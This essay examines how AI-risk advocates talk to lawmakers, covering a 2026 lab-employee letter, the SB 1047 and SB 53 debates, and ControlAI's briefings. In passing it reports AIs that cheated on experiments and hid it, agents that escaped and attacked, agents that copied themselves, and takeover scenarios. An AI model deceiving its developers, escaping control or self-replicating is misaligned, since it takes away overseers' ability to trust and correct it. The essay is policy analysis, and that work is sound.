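Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, were not among the leading signatories, although Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI supported its aim more cautiously, saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reports that Google said it was committed to developing AI safely. Meta declined to comment. The blogger Mowshowitz found xAI's staff conspicuously absent.

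The signatories were a small part of the workforce. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 267 that are anonymous. By one rough estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about a tenth of Anthropic's employees and about 3 per cent of OpenAI's had signed. The letter is good evidence that many senior people are worried, but much weaker evidence of what the average employee thinks.

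The letter suggests that adding a request can attract people whom a bare warning would not, whereas extra claims in the invented example only drive people away. Vie McCoy of OpenAI called it the first such letter to be "meaningfully reasonable", because it asks the government for something that companies cannot do on their own. Two senior Meta scientists signed it, whereas Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. The absence of the word "extinction" may have helped the 2026 letter, but the much stronger systems developed over the three years between the two texts and a recent attack by escaped agents may have mattered more.

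### One wording, several meanings

Signatories could add a personal comment, and these comments show how much they disagree despite signing the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. McCoy opposes stopping and hopes for a future with many superintelligences. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another company, signed but warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. All of them could accept the verb "pace", which doesn't commit them to a particular speed.

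In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz argues that the organisers made the best compromise they could, because more explicit wording would have lost signatures. He fears extinction himself and would have preferred stronger language, but he thinks the vagueness let people support preparations without agreeing on how bad things are.

Soares, the MIRI president, went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the shorter commute. He was harshest about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he said implies that AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. Of the three reasons the letter gives for buying time, he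 thought "address emerging risks" the strongest, but complained that it is ambiguous. He suspects readers will think of AI agents that break out and hack a company, while signatories may mean AIs that copy themselves, build their own factories and crush humanity. He would have written that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz liked this version but believed that many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop".

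He is probably right about the signatures. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Fortune that they did not want a pause. But Soares is more convincing about "emerging risks". A legislator can see that "pace" is vague and ask what it means. She has much less reason to ask about emerging risks, because she has just seen an example in the news. The earlier sentence about losing control of AI systems would tell an attentive reader part of what was feared, but not that it included extinction. Signatories who feared extinction could have said so under their own names, as Gao nearly did, but when there were 1,171 signatories, only 76 had left a comment of any kind.

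The letter had some effect on policy language. On 4 August, Representative Josh Gottheimer backed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", more than the signatories had requested. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) brought the phrase into the debate over talks with Beijing. Practical progress was slower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* observes that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

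### Whether vague statements hide the strongest case

Critics say joint statements let powerful people look responsible while leaving out the real argument. The 2023 sentence is open to this criticism. It bound nobody, and the company heads who signed it went on building stronger systems without having to say what they would give up to reduce the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy. The sentence also doesn't explain why AI might kill anyone, which Russell explained to senators in a few paragraphs.

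On the other hand, Hendrycks wanted to correct what he called a common misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers", and a list headed by Hinton, Bengio and three company heads does that at a glance, as an explanation could not. Later advocates have relied on it. Warren and Trahan cited it in their 2024 letter to Altman, and the campaign group ControlAI uses the signatures in its meetings with legislators. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, commented that credible public signals give policymakers "cover" to act on a subject they know they don't understand. A witness who can quickly establish that the worry is respectable also has more of a short meeting left to explain it.

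The risk is that the signatories will seem to support whatever the witness says next. In *AI Strategic Deception*, Westover and Blair quote the 2023 sentence as "widespread agreement among tech leaders", then recommend mandatory outside audits and proof of safety before a company may develop a system. Both proposals may be sensible, but the people who signed in 2023 endorsed neither, and a hurried legislator could easily think they had. The witness can prevent this by adding that Altman and Amodei signed the warning but the proposals are her own.

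## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over asking for less than one thinks is needed

A witness who takes care to say who proposed what may still ask for much less than she thinks necessary, because she expects the legislator to refuse the rest. In October 2023, people worried about AI began to argue openly over whether doing this is honest and whether it works. The next year, California's SB 1047 gave both sides an example to cite, but it settled very little of the dispute.

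### The charge of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, described an argument they kept hearing when they discussed a halt to AI development. The argument was that stopping all progress towards AGI would be best but is infeasible, and that anyone who asks for it loses credibility on everything else, so the sensible course is to back something milder, say nothing false and keep quiet about the rest. Leahy and Alfour called this lying. By their definition, anyone who hides their beliefs in a way that predictably leaves others with false ones is lying, whatever their intentions.

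Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous, and a pause if the safeguards aren't ready. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted the idea, called it a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour thought many supporters of these policies privately believed that development should already have stopped and that continuing had more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Because those supporters praised the policies in public without disclosing these beliefs, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that the two were in a minority even among those worried about AI.

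The moral charge rests on an argument about the Overton window. Politicians learn what is respectable partly from experts, though experts tend to treat the window as something politicians set. If every expert waits until it is respectable to ask for a halt, nobody asks and it never becomes respectable. Leahy and Alfour told colleagues who felt stuck in the window that "YOU ARE the Overton window". They wanted leading organisations and the companies' own safety staff to say publicly that in a sane world all this work would stop.

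### What the accused replied

The essay accused Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, of the "loudest silence". He replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that catastrophic risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically hard. Whether or not he called for delay loudly enough, he had not concealed the danger. That month a truck was circling Parliament Square in London with a video of him putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent. It had been hired by the campaign group ControlAI, whose director also worked at Conjecture.

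Others said they didn't hold the belief Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. One commenter, who put the overall chance of doom at roughly 35 per cent, thought that well-designed scaling policies enforced by a regulator could bring it below 5 per cent, partly by forcing a stop when one was needed. A pause in training bigger models might achieve little if chips and methods kept improving in the meantime, and someone who thinks so isn't concealing a belief that development should simply stop now.

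Under Leahy and Alfour's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to the word "lie" and compared the practice to wage campaigning. Someone who wants a minimum wage of 20 dollars an hour may campaign for 15 because 15 can pass, and that isn't dishonest unless she misrepresents her preference elsewhere. Alfour didn't accept such objections, and in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, he was exasperated by a critic who argued that leaving something out can't be a lie, because a courtroom oath has to add "the whole truth". American perjury law is mostly consistent with the critic's view, as the Bronston case shows, though Leahy and Alfour weren't calling for prosecutions.

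In a further reply, a commenter argued that AI researchers should say plainly that they fear catastrophe, but needn't all say that they want a pause. Climate scientists, the commenter said, helped their cause by saying publicly that warming was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy did it substantial harm. The distinction is a good one, but it excuses silence about a pause only for people who are unsure whether they want one. People who were sure could sometimes say so without much harm to themselves. A researcher who had just published a defence of scaling policies wrote in the same thread that, given a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, "I would absolutely press that button".

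Eli Tyre, who had talked to people in AI policy while helping to evaluate grants, explained why they hold back in the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Many of them, he thought, promoted rules against AI-designed bioweapons, which they did consider a real danger, while worrying more about an AI takeover. He wouldn't call this lying unless they played down the takeover risk when asked directly. They also feared that if enthusiastic amateurs pitched a policy clumsily, congressional staff would dismiss the amateurs and associate the policy with them, putting an established group that proposed it six months later at a disadvantage. Tyre had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who spoke openly about takeover and lost standing. He still suspected that their combined caution was keeping the Overton window from shifting, and that 50 people from respected institutions speaking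 openly would sound much less strange than Yudkowsky on his own.

Commenters in the thread also disagreed about whether Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had been candid at a hearing earlier that year. Senator Gary Peters had asked him what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Matheny answered that he didn't know, called it a really difficult question and moved on to audits and the supply of computing power. One commenter was sure that this misrepresented Matheny's real views. Another pointed out that the senator had finished by asking how fast things were moving, which Matheny may not have known. Neither could show what he privately believed, so the accusation remained unproven.

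In the comments on Mowshowitz's *AI #35* (2023), a reader recalled hearing repeatedly that the pragmatists did support strong regulation but were "just not allowed to say it", and would say so publicly when the time was right. The reader thought that time had come, since Hinton and Bengio were already talking about extinction. The simplest and most useful proposal in either discussion was that advocates should state both what they would ideally like and what they are currently asking for. An advocate who does that can lobby for the smaller request with a clear conscience. She may lose credibility by doing so, and SB 1047, which California took up a few months later, became the main example in the argument over how much credibility is lost.

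### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In its final form, it covered only models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill required the developer of such a model to write a safety plan that would keep it from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or incidents causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had to send the plan to the state's attorney general, submit to outside audits, and be able to switch off any model under its control. The late text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

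One of the bill's main backers was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an arm of the group that had published the 22-word statement on extinction the year before. The bill did not mention extinction. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and its supporters talked mostly about catastrophes and responsible development. There is a good legal reason for some of this, since a court can make a company pay for an accident that caused 500 million dollars of damage, but no one could sue after an extinction. That reason applies only to the operative clauses, though, and the drafters could still have mentioned extinction in the preamble.

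The bill changed several times before it passed. In the spring, a developer could escape most of its duties if it determined before training that a model would have no hazardous capability. The April text, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. A later draft from the California Legislature required "reasonable assurance" instead. An Assembly committee then proposed making the bill stricter by abolishing this exemption and adding third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The last round of amendments mostly weakened the bill. It lowered the standard to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. Legislators also dropped a planned state division for advanced models and left oversight to a board, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom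 vetoes bill SB 1047* reports.

Both houses passed SB 1047. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 votes in favour in the Assembly on 28 August.

### The governor's reasons

Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. Newsom mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used its system for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it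 applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*.

The fear of extinction answers the objection about size. Regulating by use, which Montgomery had also preferred in 2023, suits harms such as biased hiring. If the worry is a system that outwits its makers, regulators need to watch the most capable models, even when those models are doing something basic, and in 2024 the cost of training was a fair proxy for capability. The drafters left this argument out of the text, so their most contested choice lacked its best defence. Newsom may have known the argument anyway and vetoed the bill for other reasons, including lobbying by companies and investors.

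### Soares's argument for naming extinction

Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to write a bill strong enough to prevent it. He returned to the subject in June 2025 with *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), and set out the argument more fully when critics replied. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives a shorter version for the readers of his book. It has four premises:

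1. People whose real fear is extinction often talk about something they expect to go down better, such as terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon.
2. The substitute often goes down no better. People who do mention extinction tend to sound ashamed of it, so a cool response is a poor test of the idea itself.
3. The substitute also does harm. It uses up the listener's attention and points to the wrong remedies. It can antagonise people who would have agreed about extinction but dislike rules for lesser dangers. Listeners may also notice that the stated fear and the request don't fit together, and become suspicious.
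4. There may not be time to begin with familiar problems and work up to superintelligence over many years.

Soares concludes that speakers should name the problem they think is the main one, and that SB 1047 should have done so. He judges courage by the content of what people say, so a courageous speaker can still be polite, tell a senator that he needn't agree, and offer to work together where their interests overlap. His example of a courageous sentence is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He considers it cowardly for someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger to say that everybody can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons.

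SB 1047 bears on the third premise. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would set America behind China, and JD Vance said it would entrench the big technology firms. Soares took such remarks as a sign that politicians saw an ordinary industry trying to shut out competitors. He found this understandable, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports.

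That is a little unfair to the bill, which also contained a shutdown requirement and a ban on releasing dangerous models. But Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, likewise summarises its safeguards in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* as mostly having a policy, telling the state what it is and following it. The larger weakness is that Cruz's and Vance's objections don't depend on misunderstanding. Vance later read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI escaping human control, and an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if that began to happen. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares was encouraged that Vance was now discussing the real problem, but some of Soares's friends were discouraged that Vance had raised China again.

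### The dinner and the book

Soares's best-known evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared AI would improve itself until a superintelligence wiped out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

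The story shows that advisers can underestimate a politician. But the official already believed in the danger, so nobody's frankness had persuaded him. Soares cannot name him or share all the details, and he acknowledges that some people suspect officials of saying what their dinner companions want to hear.

Soares relies more on the reception of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He recalls that before publication they asked only seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly. A sixth, the retired general Jack Shanahan, was sceptical that the current course of AI would lead to extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. The seventh had no time. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, also recommended the book.

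Five out of seven is a striking result, and because Soares gives the denominator, it is better evidence than a page of blurbs usually is. He also discloses that famous people whom he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction mostly didn't answer, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. He says they reached others through friends of friends, and that their table of whom they had tried "quickly devolved into chaos".

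The endorsements also differ in how strongly they support the book's conclusion. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, calls the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, writes that the authors raise "an incredibly serious issue", which a person could say while doubting the conclusion. All six who responded are former officials or advisers who do not face voters, and they were judging a whole book rather than a ten-minute pitch. Serving members of Congress are closer to the audience in dispute, and Soares reports that those who praised the book privately would not yet do so in public.

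The book came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. The Guardian's reviewer largely admired it, while New Scientist's was unpersuaded. Its sales show that a blunt title need not put off readers, but a legislator in a meeting may react differently because, unlike the book's buyers, they did not choose the subject.

### The case against a franker bill

Soares's main critic in the discussion was Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. He thought that a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He also asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it, and who he thought had probably persuaded Newsom, surely would not have. Soares never named anyone who would.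 Shlegeris added that the bill as written would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, so its defeat mattered.

Shlegeris also denied that the dinner supported Soares's advice about manner. He thought it was evidence about which beliefs go over well with an official, but provided little evidence about how to voice them. The people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 were quite happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced so few constraints. He also thought a speaker shouldn't treat a contentious claim as obvious, because a listener who doesn't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot. Shlegeris tells people that AI is a huge deal, which most accept fairly easily, and signals that the idea of an AI wanting to take their things is harder to accept. Soares agreed that speakers shouldn't be condescending. He had meant that worried people shouldn't present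 their view as a fringe one when Nobel laureates and company heads share it.

Soares suspected that worried but less certain experts get lost in arguments over whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent, then sound hesitant in front of officials, although they all agree that the race to superintelligence is reckless and should stop. A commenter replied that the number matters. Someone at 25 per cent expects humanity to survive in most futures and can imagine that a movement to stop AI could make many of those futures much worse, so she can't honestly say "just stop" without adding what kind of stop she means. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime. The regime did end, but so much depended on how it ended that the bare demand was a poor one to broadcast.

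This seems to me the best objection, because it appeals to candour itself, but it doesn't justify silence. Another participant pointed out that many people who would stop AI if they could do it well end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive, so outsiders don't learn that these people would like to stop it. The commenter at 25 per cent admitted sometimes making that mistake and resolved to say more consistently, "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this".

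Finally, Shlegeris thought that the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had improved, and would have moved whatever advocates said. Soares agreed that capabilities mattered, and that conversations changed markedly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in early 2025. But congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and the dinner took place before DeepSeek's release. Soares gave at least as much credit to experiments in which AIs cheated and hid it, and to the people who bluntly presented these experiments to members of Congress. The two explanations are hard to separate, since advocates had more alarming demonstrations to show as the systems improved. ControlAI's later briefings of legislators at least provide a larger number of frank conversations to examine.

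Soares recalled telling the drafters of SB 1047 that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, and would matter more if it did pass. He warned that this memory "could easily be hindsight bias". In his view, the bill as written spread the idea that annual safety reports could more or less deal with the problem, and led people to believe they couldn't mention extinction and be taken seriously. He and Shlegeris could therefore agree that frankness would have lost votes and still disagree about whether it was worth losing them.

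### Why one veto cannot decide it

One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, thought a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares thought the veto showed that the mild message had failed. He correctly conceded that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate" between the two views.

An event should change someone's mind only if one theory made it more likely than the other did. In symbols, the odds after the veto equal the odds before it multiplied by

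P(veto | frankness would have hurt) ÷ P(veto | frankness would have helped).

Suppose that both theories gave the actual bill a 50 per cent chance of a veto. The veto then favours neither theory, so someone who was evenly divided beforehand should remain so. The theories differ mainly in what they predict for a bill that nobody introduced. The veto was one governor's decision, and the bill's earlier progress through the legislature doesn't help much either. Majorities in both houses accepted the mild presentation, which is some evidence against the claim that it made politicians suspicious, but they might also have accepted a franker one.

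The friend eventually moved a little towards Soares's view, saying that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. They also pointed out that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

### SB 53

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employee whistleblowers. It has no audit or shutdown requirement, and it omits SB 1047's general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

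This outcome gives some support to the drafter who wanted a milder bill, since Wiener asked for less and the same governor signed it. But Newsom had also commissioned a report from AI experts after the veto, which Wiener drew on, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Legislators had another year of AI progress to consider, and a 2025 California State Assembly analysis quoted a warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly leapt. Nobody can tell from this one case how much the smaller request contributed to the different result.

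SB 53 is also better evidence about how much to ask of lawmakers than about how plainly to describe the risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. That harm is far short of extinction, but the definition names loss of control directly. Newsom signed the bill, so a frightening idea can evidently become law when the duties attached to it are modest.

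The law counts against one of Soares's claims. In 2025 he suggested that SB 1047 had helped make some leading Democrats, including Newsom, more resistant to doing much about AI, but within months Newsom signed its successor, SB 53. This doesn't undermine Soares's central claim, which was that modest reporting laws wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, not that they couldn't pass. SB 53 isn't meant to stop anyone from building it. Sanders and Casar have proposed prohibiting superintelligence, so the fate of their proposal in Congress should be better evidence about frank bills than anything California has produced.

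## Telling lawmakers about extinction directly: ControlAI's briefings

Soares's evidence that officials will listen to frank talk of extinction came from one dinner and the endorsements for a book. ControlAI, the campaign group that sent the truck round Parliament Square, has tried such talk with many more of them. Its staff began writing to British parliamentarians in late 2024 without knowing any of them. By late August 2026 the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. Connor Leahy, who said in 2023 that staying silent about the danger was lying, leads its American work.

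### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez runs the British briefings and describes them in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). At first she looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to people without an introduction worked better than she had expected. She follows up "relentlessly" when they don't answer. Those who agree get a 45-minute briefing, usually from two members of staff, who explain the risk of extinction, ask the legislator to support a public statement and ask which colleagues might also be interested. Follow-up meetings deal with particular initiatives. She now mentions possible next steps earlier, because one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through a briefing to ask what they could do about the risk.

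Her first account covers just over 70 parliamentarians she met before mid-May 2025, split roughly evenly between the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Their few assistants knew little more. One told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

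García Martínez found that if she says "AI poses an extinction risk" on her own authority, the legislator asks how, and she, a policy adviser nobody has heard of, has to prove it. She therefore reads out the 2023 extinction statement and hands over the list of signatories. Some legislators are disturbed to find the heads of the AI companies on it. She then explains what worries the signatories, starting with the fact that developers grow AI systems from data and don't really understand the result. She avoids jargon, and she doesn't mention AIs that scheme against their developers until she has explained how such behaviour could arise.

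This is tailoring, but it raises extinction at the start of the meeting. Its weakness is that the list doesn't show how much experts disagree. ControlAI says on its website that no method exists to control superintelligence, and García Martínez writes that it "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Bourgon, who is at least as worried, told senators in 2023 that alignment was probably solvable. Legislators would also benefit from the House of Lords Library's drier account, which reports that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control, though some of these systems show rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need to do so.

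Some legislators suspect company heads of exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez replies by pointing to Hinton's resignation from Google and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, so García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Others assume that an AI must be conscious or evil to deceive anyone, or despair of regulating AI when governments can't even keep videos of suicides off the internet. Her list of difficulties doesn't include China, which dominates the American debate.

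### What the supporters signed

Before the campaign began, ControlAI showed its draft statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff, who told García Martínez, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026. Those early readers had badly underestimated their colleagues. This is better evidence than Soares's dinner, because there are many supporters and ControlAI publishes their names.

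However, the statement they signed is milder than that one word suggests. It begins with the fact that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction, which a signatory can acknowledge without agreeing with them. The signatories then assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They don't ask for a ban, although ControlAI wants one.

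García Martínez explains that her team began to argue for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem better. ControlAI was therefore blunt about the danger from the start but introduced the remedy gradually, whereas the drafters of SB 1047 had been gradual about both. The group is blunter still in the United States, where it openly asks members of Congress for a global prohibition and declines to support pauses on building data centres because they would not deal with the risk of extinction.

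| Date | Result that ControlAI reports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 70 UK parliamentarians briefed, 1 in 3 supportive | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | over 110 UK supporters, about 1 in 2 of those briefed; two House of Lords debates | Andrea |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers briefed in all countries, and over 90 US congressional offices | Andrea |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 UK supporters | lgonza |
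| August 2026 | over 400 lawmakers briefed; over 125 UK and 30 Canadian supporters | ControlAI |

The January and March figures come from ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, who posts as Andrea (2026). The May figure comes from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who declare a conflict of interest because some ControlAI staff founded the group they belong to.

García Martínez says support grew slowly to about ten names, steadily to 40 or 50, and then faster, as supporters introduced their colleagues. In February 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The number of signatures doesn't support this. It passed 100 in December 2025, took until May to reach 125, and in August ControlAI was still describing it as "over 125". Perhaps the staff had moved on to promoting a ban, or the most receptive parliamentarians had already signed.

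### One in two of whom?

The "one in two" is more precisely 48.5 per cent, and lgonza explains that it counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026, which would have produced about 78 signatures if the rate applied to all of them. The other 47 or so supporters presumably signed without a meeting or before it started. The assessment attributes five to ten of them to emails from constituents.

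Andrea writes that the British campaign started with "cold outreach to all lawmakers". The two Houses of Parliament and the three devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members between them. (The assessment puts the 125 supporters at 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which would imply about 1,400, but that looks too low.) On these rough numbers:

- 160 meetings ÷ 1,700 approached ≈ 9 per cent who took a meeting
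- 78 signatures after a meeting ÷ 1,700 ≈ 5 per cent
- all 125 supporters ÷ 1,700 ≈ 7 per cent

Half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI signed, which is therefore about one in twenty of those it approached. That isn't a poor result for unsolicited email, and a busy MP who never replies has not rejected the message. But people who give a stranger 45 minutes to talk about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than those who don't, so there is little reason to expect that half of the remaining 1,500 would sign if ControlAI met them.

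It is also unclear how much the briefings achieved. The success rate rose from a third to a half as the staff gained practice and could show legislators the names of colleagues. But AI was advancing quickly over the same period, and García Martínez acknowledges that this visible progress and sexualised deepfakes helped. Some legislators may come to the subject without a campaigner's help. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 at which a discussion that included chatbots and government data turned towards fears of destruction as each member spoke. ControlAI has no comparison group of similar legislators it did not brief.

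As a partial substitute, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in a year, and Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year. Both worked on subjects that parliamentarians already knew well. But the Big Ask, a climate campaign by Friends of the Earth, gathered 412 MPs' signatures and won an act of Parliament within three and a half years. Most of ControlAI's supporters also don't make the decisions. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

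ControlAI's record shows that mentioning extinction to lawmakers needn't end the conversation. The main gap in its evidence about frankness is that it reports no comparable meetings in which its staff used a softer message, so the record can't establish that mentioning extinction wins more support than starting with the attack on Hugging Face would have.

ControlAI could find out fairly cheaply. It can't meet every legislator at once, so it could choose at random whom to invite this year and whom to invite next year. Researchers could then compare the two groups' speeches, questions and votes, all of which Parliament publishes. They would have to count everyone invited, including those who never replied, or the comparison would again be skewed by legislators who were willing to meet. ControlAI could also choose at random whether each meeting opens with extinction or with cyberattacks. With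 80 meetings of each kind, researchers could reliably detect only a large difference in the share of legislators who sign, a little over 20 percentage points, but even that would be better evidence than the veto of a single bill.

### From signatures to bills

Signing a statement takes a legislator little effort, so supporters' later actions are more informative. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, one about an international moratorium. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill, drafted with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened, for example, severe and widespread harm to human life. It would also require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs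 co-sponsored the amendment, compared with about 46 who had signed ControlAI's statement by May. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment in early May.

Sobel went further on 8 September 2026, introducing a bill written by ControlAI to ban superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The bill is still an advance on the 2024 statement, because a member of the governing party put his name to the ban that ControlAI had wanted all along.

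In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea credits this work with parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, at which Miotti, Leahy, Bourgon and the physicist Max Tegmark testified. Legislators may have had other reasons for holding the hearings, but hearings are stronger evidence of interest than a name on a list because they take up a committee's time and create a public record.

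### Hinton on Capitol Hill

Bernie Sanders held his own briefing in Washington on 16 September 2026. He invited senators of both parties to hear Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that they would have an hour and that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Members of the House also came. Nobody took minutes or testified under oath because it was not a formal hearing, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. Reporters learned what happened only from participants' accounts afterwards.

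Hinton was as plain with reporters as ControlAI is with MPs. When they asked how long Congress had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". He also said AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed down.

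Almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report that draws on NBC News. Kennedy said afterwards that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species was reason to take it seriously, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a worldwide solution. Elizabeth Warren thought only the last few minutes remained to get meaningful control over AI agents that had begun to copy themselves.

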